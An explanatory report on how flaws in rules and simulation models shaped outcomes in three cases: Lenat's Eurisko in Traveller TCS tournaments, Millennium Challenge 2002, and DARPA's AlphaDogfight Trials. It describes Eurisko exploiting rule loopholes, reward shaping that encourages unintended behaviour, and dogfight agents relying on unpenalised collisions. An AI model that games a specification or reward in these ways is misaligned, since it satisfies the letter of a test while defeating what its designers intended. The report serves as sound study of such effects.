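After the 1981 season, Doug Housman, who ran tournaments for the game, listed proposed changes in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982). He observed that the winners were "the Rocks" rather than the sleek "Star Destroyers" players had expected, and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. The surviving copy is dated 4 February 1982 and includes comments from two readers, signed BE and THS.

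Housman thought the unlimited supply of missiles was easily the greatest problem, since some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result. The draft gives a triple turret thirty missiles, enough for ten turns of fire, and makes players carry any more in magazines at thirty to the ton. This would end the 400-turn games, but Lenat's typical battle was over in five exchanges, before any turret would have run out. The draft also mistakenly counts forty 50-kilogram missiles to the metric ton, when the correct number is twenty.

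The change to battery damage would have hurt the 1981 fleet more. Any hit on a turret-mounted battery would destroy it outright, except on ships under 500 tons. The two spare batteries on a Eurisko-class ship would absorb two hits instead of seven.

Housman proposed that a natural 12, meaning two sixes before any modifiers, should always hit a fighter, even one that was otherwise impossible to hit. Two dice show 12 once in 36 rolls on average, so 72 shots that would all have missed under the old rule would score an average of two hits, with a 13% chance that they all miss. Each hit must still get through the target's defences and do damage. A matching change applied to armour so thick that even the best damage roll, a natural 2, had no effect. After a 2, the attacker could roll again with the armour counting for six points less.

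The patch covered "fighters", so a referee would have had to decide whether Lenat's 1,000-ton lifeboat was one. BE suggested a version for all ships, in which a natural 12 earned only a second roll with six added. If hitting a ship requires a 14, the second roll must be 8 or more, and 72 shots yield 0.8 hits on average. If it requires an 18, they yield 0.06, so the ship would remain almost as safe as before.

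A fixed chance per shot also favours whichever fleet fires more shots. Twenty ships with one big gun each would roll a natural 12 about once every two rounds, while seventy-five ships with ten missile batteries each would roll about 21 of them every round. The patch would have made the lifeboats vulnerable while helping the missile fleets that had won in 1981.

Housman had tried the changes only in consolation rounds, the games for players already out of the main contest, and planned to use them in regular play once they were official. Lenat's papers show what happened to some of them:

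| Subject | Housman's draft | What Lenat reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs in battle | Abolish them | Banned for 1982 |
| Huge guns | Make them harder to knock out | Much cheaper in 1982 |
| Drop tanks | Require tugs to handle them | Due to disappear in 1983 |
| Missile magazines | Limit the supply | Nothing |
| Natural 2 and 12 | Give every shot some chance | Nothing |
| Turret batteries | Lost at the first hit | Nothing |
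| Damaged ships | Let players abandon them | Nothing |

Lenat clearly confirms only one of the draft's changes for 1982, the ban on repairs. This alone made the lifeboat nearly worthless, because a fleet hiding behind it could no longer recover. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* mentions another change that is not in the draft. In 1981 Lenat had used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships could immediately trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The organisers slowed the exchange for 1982.

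### The second win

Lenat told Johnson that GDW published the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, too late for a search as long as the first. But the surviving copy of Housman's draft comes from the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, where it is in a directory labelled with the initials DBL. If these stand for Douglas B. Lenat, he had seen the likely changes five months before the tournament.

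Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of Eurisko's general heuristics still applied. Its preference for nearly extreme designs soon led to a ship with almost no defences. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. The fleet won the tournament when its opponent in the final again resigned without firing a shot.

Lenat also says that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not lower the fleet's agility. Players who later studied the published rules found nothing that allowed this. In the discussion that Pete started, one player suggests that a referee must have permitted it, and Pete guesses that a more agile fleet could choose its fighting range.

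Housman's draft offers another possible explanation. It would have let players abandon damaged ships, which would then no longer count. BE adds that only ships in the lines or making attack runs should count towards fleet agility. Under those two rules, abandoning a damaged ship would have had the same effect as sinking it. The final rules would settle the matter, but neither they nor the fleet list has been found, so the story depends on Lenat's account.

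The best-known account of the organisers' reaction comes from Lenat, who told Johnson that they asked the Eurisko team not to compete again and said they would end the tournaments if it won in 1983. Lenat was still looking forward to the next contest in the 1983 paper, which he last revised in October 1982, so the request probably came after that. Loren Wiseman of GDW gives a milder recollection on a later page of the players' discussion, *Eurisko and TCS*. Someone had once asked Wiseman why the company did not get Lenat to suggest rules that would lead to the fleets it wanted, and the answer was that nobody had thought to ask him.

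### How much credit the program deserves

Accounts of the ships differ. In Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 version, Eurisko won with a vast number of tiny, undefended ships. But the published list, Lenat's paper and Housman's remark about rocks, which was written within months of the event, all show heavy armour in 1981. Gladwell's description is closer to the unarmoured fleet of 1982, so the two tournaments have probably been mixed up.

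Lenat was one of three national tournament winners in 1981, rather than the sole national champion. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) lists tournaments in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, each with a different winner and no play-off between them.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He said the program came up with all the innovative designs. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he read the results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded promising ones. These choices steered the search from one night to the next. No one ran the program without his guidance for comparison, so the percentages are only his impression.

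The runner-up's fleet in 1981 is better evidence of what the program added. It also had many heavily armoured ships with few large guns, and nothing suggests that a program like Eurisko had designed them, so a person could evidently find the main idea unaided. Lenat's fleet differed in having lifeboats and ships to destroy them, which decided the final.

The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the victory may reveal more about the game than about Eurisko. If fleet design decides most battles, any program that can play thousands of them has a great advantage over people who need hours of dice rolling to finish one. A commenter adds that automating the bookkeeping may account for much of the success. The post proposes testing this by giving the same task to standard machine learning methods. If a simple search also found the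 armoured missile ships and the lifeboats, Eurisko's ability to revise its own heuristics would deserve little of the credit.

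## Errors where live forces meet computer models: Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military experiment, linked 42 computer models from different armed services to one another and to real ships, aircraft and troops. On the fourth day, the opposing force, Red, led by the retired Marine Corps general Paul Van Riper, attacked first and sank much of the US force's (Blue's) fleet in the simulation. The control group then restored most of the ships. Participants disagreed about whether the attack had exposed a weakness in the US Navy or in the models, and both sides had evidence.

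### An experiment built around an exercise

Congress ordered the event, and the US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The command says more than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the cost at $250 million. About 80% of the forces existed only in computers, according to an official news story, *Virtual Battle Space Blends Reality with Simulation* (2002).

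The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning a war in weeks rather than months. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue commander controlled more than half of a Middle Eastern country, held islands in a vital waterway and backed several terrorist groups. The ideas under test included operational net assessment and effects-based operations. Operational net assessment was a database and a method of analysis that treated the enemy as a set of connected systems, so that a staff could predict the enemy's reaction to each move. Effects-based operations combined military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure.

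In September 2002, Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told reporters that both ideas had grown out of a tabletop wargame in 2000 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The wargame suggested that Blue could not get ahead of the rogue commander's decisions by military means alone, and that a headquarters assembled after a crisis had begun was too slow. In 2001 the command held a smaller experiment, Unified Vision, to test its answers to these problems. Cash said that the real surprises came there, especially from a shared network on which commanders and staffs at every level could talk at once. The American commands for the Middle East and for special operations took part, and by Cash's account they applied the lessons in Afghanistan a few months later.

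Millennium Challenge was the next step, and Cash said its task was to refine or refute the ideas. The written analysis plan, however, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejecting it. Van Riper quotes the plan in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), the report he wrote as the event was ending.

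Congress had also required live forces, which made the experiment much harder to stop or repeat. General W. F. Kernan, who led the command, said at the September briefing that he had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours because the services needed them for real operations. He had about 17 days for the whole event, and he did not want to waste the troops' training time.

### How the models shared a battle

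*Reflections on Building the Joint Experimental Federation*, by Ceranowicz, Torpey and other engineers who built the federation, describes how its models worked together. A Navy model called JSAF simulated ships, naval aircraft, shore-based anti-ship missiles and some of the civilian traffic. An Air Force model, AWSIM, simulated most of the other aircraft on both sides, and a third model simulated troops on land. Each model broadcast the positions of its own units to the others. When a weapon exploded, the model that had fired it reported the explosion, and the model that simulated the target calculated the damage.

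Suppose a Red aircraft in AWSIM launches a missile at a Blue ship in JSAF. The ship can defend itself only if JSAF receives the missile as a moving object, recognises its type and has a rule for shooting at it. If AWSIM sends only the final explosion, the ship cannot shoot the missile down.

The engineers found many disagreements between the models. AWSIM deleted aircraft as soon as they were destroyed, but in two other models they fell to the ground and stayed there as wrecks. At first AWSIM's pilots kept attacking these wrecks and followed them into the ground. Some models treated a near miss as a complete miss and others as a direct hit.

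Annette Ratzenberger, the head of the engineering team, said in *Virtual Battle Space Blends Reality with Simulation* that her staff had "tested and validated" more than 110,000 pairings of weapon and target. Ceranowicz and colleagues, however, reported that most of the models could not show how they had calculated damage, so experts checked the most likely pairings by hand, and that the team found no practical way to verify the damage under all conditions. Ratzenberger's own figures, 400 kinds of platform and 600 kinds of munition, give 240,000 possible pairings. Many would never occur, but the damage in each also depended on factors such as the speed and angle of the hit.

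The federation had to keep pace with real command equipment and live troops, so the simulation ran in real time. The engineers gave up the coordinated clock that would have let them reproduce a run, because it would have slowed the models and one failed computer could have stopped all the others. They also planned for only one run. As a result, nobody could simply correct one fault and replay a battle that had gone in a surprising way.

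*Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003) describes an experiment the Navy held at the same time. The sea off Southern California stood in for the waterway, and four Californian islands for those that Red had seized. The scenario gave Blue two aircraft carrier groups and two amphibious groups. The real ships included two destroyers, an amphibious assault ship and two submarines, but no aircraft carrier, so most of Blue's fleet existed only in the simulation.

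### The attack of 27 July

Van Riper, who ordered the attack, wrote the fullest account of it in a report that he dated 12 August 2002 and classified secret. Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive, requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, after five agencies had reviewed it. Van Riper had an interest in showing that Red had fought well and that control had treated it unfairly, but he graded each restriction by how much it would distort the assessment and called several minor.

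Red originally planned to use a 17-day gap in the scenario, before the official start, to lay mines and fire missiles at American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. Control refused because Blue would have had no time to rewrite its orders. A carrier group and an amphibious group therefore began the game inside the Gulf.

On 23 July Red received a warning that American forces would use all necessary means to stop it from taking certain actions. A second document gave Red until 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July to meet eight conditions, and Van Riper expected Blue to attack then. He had tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed a strike with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second amphibious group came through the strait, and he concluded that he had to strike first.

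Red's leaders assumed that Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so they sent the most sensitive messages by courier and signalled aircraft with flashing lights from control towers instead of by radio. They also gave subordinates broad orders that needed little further communication. Blue still had a warning in an intelligence summary of 15 July, which noted that Red's training over water was consistent with an attack in which surface- and air-launched missiles would reach an important American ship at nearly the same time.

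Red struck with aircraft, surface-launched missiles and ballistic missiles. According to Gallup and colleagues, the targets were the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* and its escorts and the amphibious group led by the *Tarawa*. Blue's simulated defences destroyed twelve ballistic missiles between 11:01 and 11:14 GMT, so the battle had begun about three hours before the deadline. The National Security Archive says that Red defeated the battle group in ten minutes.

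A retired naval officer went through the recorded hits ship by ship and found that Blue had lost major warships as well as four amphibious ships. He had thirty years' experience in surface warfare and had commanded a group that teaches sailors damage control. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It declared several ships fully operational that the table in Van Riper's report lists as out of action. The control group had started with the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue and worked backwards to the number of losses.

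Two popular stories about the attack remain unverified. In one, Red's motorcycle couriers travelled at the speed of light because the simulation delivered their messages instantly. Van Riper mentions couriers, but neither he nor Kernan describes such an error. In the other, Red's small boats carried missiles that were too heavy for them. Van Riper lists small boats, fishing vessels and captured freighters among the assets that had "minimal effects", so overloaded boats, if there were any, would explain little of the loss. The Navy practised against swarms of boats that summer, but with real vessels in separate events.

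### Kernan's explanation

At the September briefing, a reporter asked Kernan whether he had learned anything from the sinking of the fleet. He said it had revealed two faults in the set-up.

The first error came from the movements of the real ships. Off California, ships in training may use only certain lanes, which keep them clear of merchant traffic. "Didn't even think about it," Kernan said of the lanes. When the live amphibious ships entered the lanes, the software moved the simulated fleet to the same place. This put ships that would normally have stayed beyond the horizon, with room to use their defences, within sight of the shore at about the time Red attacked.

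The second fault was in the ships' simulated automatic defences. The Navy's model represented conventional war on the open sea, but this scenario was full of airliners and merchant ships. When the operators switched the defences on, the defences fired at the civilian traffic, so the operators switched them off. Another reporter said Van Riper had attributed most of the naval losses to cruise missiles. Kernan thought the missing defences might explain those losses, but he had not yet studied the question.

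Both faults are what this report calls artifacts, and both helped Red. The fleet's position is the less clear-cut case, because the scenario also brought ships close to land. The *Tarawa* group had just come through a strait that Van Riper calls "SOH", presumably the Strait of Hormuz, which is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A ship in the middle of the narrowest part is less than 20 kilometres from land, about as far as a lookout 30 metres above the water can see to the horizon. Some of Blue's ships would therefore have been within easy reach of shore-based missiles whatever the software did, though this does not justify putting a whole carrier group in view of the coast.

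One reporter asked whether the experiment had been a test of fighting in crowded coastal waters. Cash did not think so, and said the command had been studying how staffs make decisions. The Navy's half of the event, however, was meant to test coastal fighting. Gallup and colleagues describe its scenario as a combination of submarines, mines, coastal cruise missiles and other threats in a difficult coastal setting.

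The missing defences are harder to justify. A real crew surrounded by airliners and tankers would hesitate before firing, perhaps for too long. A good model would include that hesitation rather than switch the defences off, which stops the ship from firing at all. Kernan spoke of "some of these self-defense systems" without saying which, so the ships may have kept others.

### A recount that corrected one fault

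After the battle, the analysts found another fault, this time in the links between the models. One type of Blue missile could not shoot down missiles launched from the air. The same retired officer therefore went through the results again and removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

A likely cause is the way the forces were divided between the models. Most of Red's aircraft were in the Air Force's model, while the Blue ships and the shore-based missiles were in the Navy's, so a missile fired from an aircraft, unlike one fired from the shore, had to cross from one model to the other. Van Riper does not give the technical details needed to confirm this.

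The recount favoured Blue on this one fault. It assumed that the ships would have stopped every air-launched missile, which no real defence could be relied on to do, and it ignored the defensive missiles they would have used up. But it kept the fleet close to the shore and still counted every hit by other missiles, including any that the disabled defences might have prevented. It therefore does not show that Blue would have lost all but one of the same ships in a fair fight.

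Correcting faults one at a time can also hide their combined effect. Suppose ten ships each take two hits from air-launched missiles and two from shore-based missiles, and two hits are enough to sink a ship. Removing either set of hits alone saves no ships, but removing both saves all ten. An analyst who tried each correction separately would wrongly conclude that missile defence made no difference.

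A full recount of Blue's ship losses would have moved the fleet back to the distance its commander would have chosen and given the ships defences that could tell an airliner from a missile. Van Riper's report does not contain one, and Kernan and Cash did not offer one. Kernan said he wanted to compare interpretations with Van Riper point by point. That might have settled what each man meant, but not how many ships Blue would have lost.

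### Errors that helped Blue

The models also gave Blue advantages it would not have had in a war. In the clearest case, Blue defended itself against ballistic missiles by firing 117 ship-launched interceptors of a new type during the exercise. The Navy did not expect the first 50 of these until 2008, a year after the war in the scenario. Even if they had arrived a year early, Blue would have been 67 short. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success against ballistic missiles, including the twelve it destroyed on 27 July.

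Red had to document in detail every capability it requested, and it received only what its country could reasonably be expected to own by 2007. Blue's forces included an undersea surveillance system that was still a concept and had no approved requirement. The models also did not properly represent a Red system for diverting laser-guided weapons from their targets, which made Red's best air defence missiles easier to destroy. Van Riper thought the exercise was too coarse to show how much most of these differences mattered.

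Links to real equipment gave Blue other advantages. The organisers calculated the flow of Blue's reinforcements on a computer that was also supporting real operations and had little spare memory. Red planned a terrorist attack for 27 July to shoot down an airliner carrying Blue troops or supplies, but Control refused because no one could stop or change the computer run. This protected Blue's supply line from the attack regardless of its defences. Red could also launch its ballistic missiles only during set hours and with advance notice, which Van Riper cites as an example of the models' ties to real-world systems restricting Red.

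Red's terrorist groups carried out 22 successful attacks, 13 of them in neighbouring countries and nine in Blue's own area of operations. Van Riper saw hardly any effect on Blue and blamed control for not working out the consequences. The models covered much of Red's infrastructure but none of Blue's or the neutral countries', so umpires had to assess attacks on those by hand. Van Riper considered that particular gap unimportant.

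### Control takes over Red

The restored fleet let the exercise continue, but the live events still had to run on schedule. Paratroops were due to land while the transport aircraft were available, and Red's air defences were still working in the simulation. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders for Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The director's reason was that Blue had not yet created the conditions for a landing, and that Red's positions in the models had to match the live events.

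Messages from control that Van Riper reproduces show what this meant in practice. Some of Red's air defence units were to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If Blue's attacks did not destroy them in time, control would turn them off in the model. Control also planned to open a corridor through Red's coastal missiles and adjusted the number of Red troops at the places where Blue would land. Other decisions followed:

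| Date | Decision by control | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | At night Blue may start a fight, but Red may not | Too few staff to play around the clock |
| 29 July | Red may not use the nerve agent sarin | It does not fit the Red commander's character |
| 1 August | Red may not use chemical weapons | Blue's response would need a higher level of secrecy |
| 5 August | Red's troops surrender two of four islands | Blue is too weak to attack all four |
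| 5–9 August | Control sets the Red commander's location each day until Blue kills him | Blue cannot find him in the models |

The night rule began as a limit on Red's offensives and changed twice in the first week. The first change, on 28 July, banned all movement by Red's ships at night, and the second produced the uneven version in the table. Van Riper considered the resulting confusion unimportant, but thought the lack of normal night fighting had significantly weakened the test.

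Red was refused the use of chemical weapons for different reasons on different occasions. Van Riper objected that the character written for Red's commander was clearly willing to use them if Blue landed on the mainland. Cash said that Van Riper had not kept to the character. Kernan gave a more practical reason. In a war, he said, Blue would have waited for a contaminated landing area to clear or gone somewhere else, but he had the aircraft for only 36 hours and few places in the United States where troops could train. These limits justified protecting the live landing, but they also meant that Blue never had to show it could cope with a delay that Red had good reason to cause.

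Kernan defended all of this as normal practice for an experiment. He said that Van Riper had seen the event as an exercise between two forces, while the command had to meet all its experimental objectives. He granted that much of the criticism was valid from Red's point of view, but denied "emphatically" that the command had decided anything in advance.

The command's final report conceded more than its commander did. An encyclopedia article, *Millennium Challenge 2002*, quotes the report as finding that Red's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* also reports that the command acknowledged constraining free play so that Blue would win. Van Riper and the command therefore agree that the outcome was scripted, so Blue's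 final victory is not evidence that its concept works.

### What the sinking can show

In the best-known reading, held by the National Security Archive among others, Red exposed a real weakness: the battle was a warning that the US military was vulnerable to low-tech warfare, and a foretaste of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Red's methods of communication fit this description, and neither of the two faults Kernan described explains why they worked. Red's weapons fit it less well. The Archive says that the attack came from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, but before the exercise started, control had refused the plan to fire from merchant ships, and Van Riper thought that captured freighters had achieved little. Kernan said that Red relied mainly on conventional forces. The battle is better evidence that a coordinated missile attack can surprise a fleet than that speedboats can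 sink an aircraft carrier.

Kernan's reading, that the losses were largely an artifact of the exercise, is also plausible, though no one has measured how large the artifact was. But it doesn't follow that Van Riper exploited a fault in the simulator. He says that the organisers cut his computer off from Blue's data, and that filters removed Blue's true positions from the displays he used. His reasons for attacking were the ultimatum, the failed talks and the arrival of more ships, not any knowledge that Blue's defences were off. Kernan did complain that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", but he was referring to the landings and the chemical weapons, not the attack on the fleet. On this evidence, Red used a sensible tactic, and faults in the models made it more successful by an unknown amount.

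The evidence is stronger for the third reading, which concerns the ideas under test. Operational net assessment was supposed to tell Blue's staff what the enemy would do. Cash, who could watch both sides, saw the attack coming and wondered why the staff did not. He said of the assessment, "obviously, it failed." Blue's commander had sensed the danger from talking to other commanders, but his staff's analysis did not support him. This failure came before the first missile was launched, so it does not depend on how close the ships were to the shore or whether their defences worked.

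A single missed warning does not prove that net assessment was a bad idea. Kernan said that people had built the database by hand, without the software it needed, and Cash admitted that the command had made the staff use new tools while keeping the old way of planning. But the evidence in favour of net assessment is also weak. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander presented a planned special forces raid as a success for net assessment. Van Riper said that the information for the raid had come straight from a cell in the control group and that the organisers had connected it to the database afterwards.

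A strike on a store of chemical weapons raises the same difficulty. On 5 August Blue bombed the last such site from the air, and control ruled that the bombs had destroyed it completely without causing any casualties. In September Kernan and Cash described what seems to be the same strike. By then they had concluded that it would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians, though control's ruling had let Blue carry on as if it had done neither. Cash wanted to know why this risk was missing from the net assessment.

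Kernan took only two of the command's four main ideas forward for approval: the permanent core staff and a group that linked the military to other government agencies. He said that effects-based operations were not ready and that the tools for net assessment did not yet exist. He was most confident about equipment. A communications system that had cost about $500,000 let Blue's commander plan with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying in a C-17, and he lost contact for only about 15 minutes while moving from the aircraft to a ship. The radio link was real, so control could script the enemy's surrender without affecting this result.

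## Simplified weapons, sensors and safety rules: air combat agents

In August 2020, a learning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, fights between aircraft close enough to see each other. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition for eight teams of developers run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. As in Millennium Challenge, the models simplified weapons and defences, and the simplifications affected who won. But each dogfight involved only two aircraft and one weapon, and the published rules are detailed enough to calculate the effect of some of these simplifications.

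### Two aircraft and a cone

The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator, which ran much faster than real time. Its core was JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*).

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes what Lockheed Martin's agent could observe. Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator gave the agent its own position, speed, orientation, fuel and health, along with the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and health, all without sensor noise. The agent therefore never had to find its opponent or estimate where the opponent was heading. It used these observations to set the throttle and the control surfaces.

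Neither aircraft fired a gun. Each had an invisible cone in front of its nose, and an opponent inside the cone lost health. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, gives the cone as 3,000 feet long and 1 degree wide. Pope and colleagues specify that it extended 1 degree to each side of the nose and began 500 feet ahead. At a distance of d feet within that range, the damage was

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500.

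At a range of 500 feet, an aircraft lost one unit of health per second, and at 2,000 feet it lost 0.4. A fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, or in a draw after 300 seconds. An aircraft that dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, the "hard deck", lost the fight immediately.

American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gun shots from ahead, at an angle of more than 135 degrees from the target's tail. The simulator enforced neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely".

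### How the two best agents trained

Heron Systems, a small American company, trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks on at least four billion examples. Falco fought a league of 102 other agents, which had different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, credits this variety with helping Falco beat opponents it had never met. He also credits Falco's smooth control. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many competitors seemed to do so fifty times. The slower rate forced it to plan its path for the next three seconds to keep the opponent inside the narrow cone.

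The simulator's own reward counted only the damage an agent dealt, and an untrained agent almost never points its nose within 1 degree of a moving aircraft. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards for behaviour that should lead to a hit. DeMay and colleagues warn that this method, called reward shaping, is prone to encouraging behaviour the designers didn't intend.

The team trained three separate policies and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. The control-zone policy earned rewards for getting behind the opponent, where a pilot can answer any defensive move. The other two, an aggressive and a conservative shooter, lost points according to the angle θ between their nose and the opponent:

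penalty = (θ / 180)^(4/9).

The exponent makes the last few degrees the most valuable. Turning from 10 degrees off target to 1 degree saves about five times as many points as turning from 90 degrees to 81. Pope and colleagues explain that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on, because the formula does not depend on which way the opponent is facing. Only the control-zone policy had a penalty for getting too close, and it applied only to approaches from behind because it was meant to prevent overshooting.

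### The results

In the semi-finals, Heron beat Aurora Flight Systems by 17 kills to 2, and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

Falco then fought "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual reality headset. The five fights all started from neutral positions and took about ten minutes in total. Falco won the first four quickly at the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters pass each other.

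In the fifth fight, Banger survived the early merges by manoeuvring sharply up and down, then took the fight towards the hard deck. This was sensible because earlier versions of Falco had broken that altitude limit in almost half of the fights they started on the defensive. Heron had since concentrated on fixing this weakness, and Falco stayed above the limit and won.

Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. According to Pope and colleagues, it took aggressive shots from ahead and from the side, and took advantage of mistakes that let it get behind the pilot. In testing, the version that Lockheed entered won 191 of 300 fights against three other agents, and only eight of those wins came from the opponent flying below the hard deck.

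### Why close head-on shots paid off

A fighter must outmanoeuvre its opponent before it can shoot from behind, but from a neutral start it can take a head-on shot within seconds. The reward for a head-on shot depends on how close the attacker gets.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at about 370 knots each, so that the distance between them shrinks by 1,250 feet per second. Adding up the damage formula along the way gives the share of the opponent's health, taken as one unit, that an attacker removes in a single pass:

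| Attacker stops aiming at | Opponent's health removed | Time left before a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 feet | 4% | 2.0 seconds |
| 2,000 feet | 16% | 1.6 seconds |
| 1,500 feet | 36% | 1.2 seconds |
| 1,000 feet | 64% | 0.8 seconds |
| 500 feet | 100% | 0.4 seconds |

An attacker that keeps aiming at its opponent until they are 500 feet apart can win the fight in one two-second pass. Nearly two-thirds of the damage comes in the last 1,000 feet, where a human pilot would be getting out of the way.

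The 500-foot rule would have removed most of this advantage. If both aircraft broke away in opposite directions at nine times the force of gravity, they would need about 1.3 seconds to open a gap of 500 feet. They would have to stop aiming at about 1,640 feet, after removing 30% of each other's health. If only one turned away, it would have to start at about 2,320 feet, after removing 7% of its opponent's health. Real aircraft would have to turn away even earlier, because they need time to begin a turn. The rule on angles would have banned the shot altogether.

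A head-on attacker is also in its opponent's cone. Bell told Aviation Week that Heron won many of its fights with Lockheed in this position, because Lockheed's aim slipped for fractions of a second while Heron's held. If one agent holds its aim for the whole pass and the other holds it for an average of 80% of the pass, the first wins with a fifth of its health left, and the simulator counts this as a full win. A real pilot would hardly accept that exchange as a standard tactic, especially against an enemy with more aircraft.

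### Which part of the win was real

Much of Falco's accuracy depended on perfect information. At 1,000 feet, the edge of the cone is only 17 feet from its centre line, so an error of 20 feet in the target's position could turn a hit into a miss. The laboratory had designed Banger's headset display to match what the agents received, but Banger had to read the display, while Falco received exact numbers. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the wins. Better sensors could preserve some of this advantage in a real aircraft, but the trials did not measure how quickly it would shrink as errors grew.

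The gun model made accurate aim more valuable than it would be in a real fight. A real pilot must decide when to fire, has limited ammunition and must aim ahead of a crossing target because shells take time to arrive. Bell admitted that the cone spared Heron from teaching an agent when to fire. The missing flight time matters less in a head-on shot, because the target hardly moves across the sight. The more important omission for these shots is that damage had no effect until health reached zero, so an aircraft with 5% of its health left could fly and aim as well as an undamaged one.

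Missing safety rules are harder to classify, because the simulator left out two different things. One was the training rules, which would not bind an enemy in a war. An agent that breaks such a rule has not exploited an error in a model, and neither have the boats that use the civilian lane in the invented strait. Banger was still at a disadvantage, because years of training had made close passes and head-on shots uncomfortable. Banger said that "the AI would exploit that".

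The other omission was the danger of collision. The published rules list the cone and the hard deck as the ways to lose a fight, so hitting the opponent apparently carried no penalty. If a policy flies within half a second of a collision because collisions carry no penalty, it relies on an error in the model, and that part of its advantage is an exploit. A commander might still accept the risk for an aircraft with nobody on board. Banger, speaking of an autonomous aircraft facing a single opponent, would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy".

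The rest of the agents' success came from good flying. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled to stay in the air. By August 2020, most teams had agents that could attack, defend and fight from neutral positions with recognisable fighter manoeuvres. Falco had to follow an expert towards the hard deck without crossing it to get its fifth win, and Lockheed's agent won partly by getting behind its opponent. These skills don't depend on collisions going unpenalised. One of the simulation's omissions even favoured the human, who didn't feel the physical strain of hard turns.

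The trials did not include a rerun with noisy sensors, a realistic gun and a penalty for collisions, so nobody can say how many of the five fights Falco would still have won. Javorsek's aim was to build trust, and he told Aviation Week that convincing even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions would be a success. Banger trusted the agent's fine control and its ability to score kills. But in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of conference slides, Javorsek (2021) called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an adversary who had it. The trials are good evidence that an agent can aim an aircraft better than a person when both know exactly where the target is, but they did not test an air war between assisted and unassisted pilots.

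### Safety rules become constraints

The trials prepared for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which was to move the agents from simulators to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. ACE skipped the small drones because it could use the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents from four organisations flew the X-62A in December 2022 against simulated adversaries, with simulated weapons. In September 2023, an agent flew it against a real F-16 with a human pilot.

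An agent that had learned to ignore collisions could not fly near real people, and the 2020 agent had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe (The Washington Times, 2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then managed ACE, said that agents consistently beat human pilots in later simulations, but that these simulations lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the team added such rules before the live fights. Some of the earlier wins may therefore have involved turns that would have damaged a real F-16.

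The team trained and tested the agents on requirements covering the aircraft's flight limits, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire, according to the Defense Department's summary of the programme, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, defined a trusted agent as one that achieves the objectives of the fight while complying with the norms that human pilots learn.

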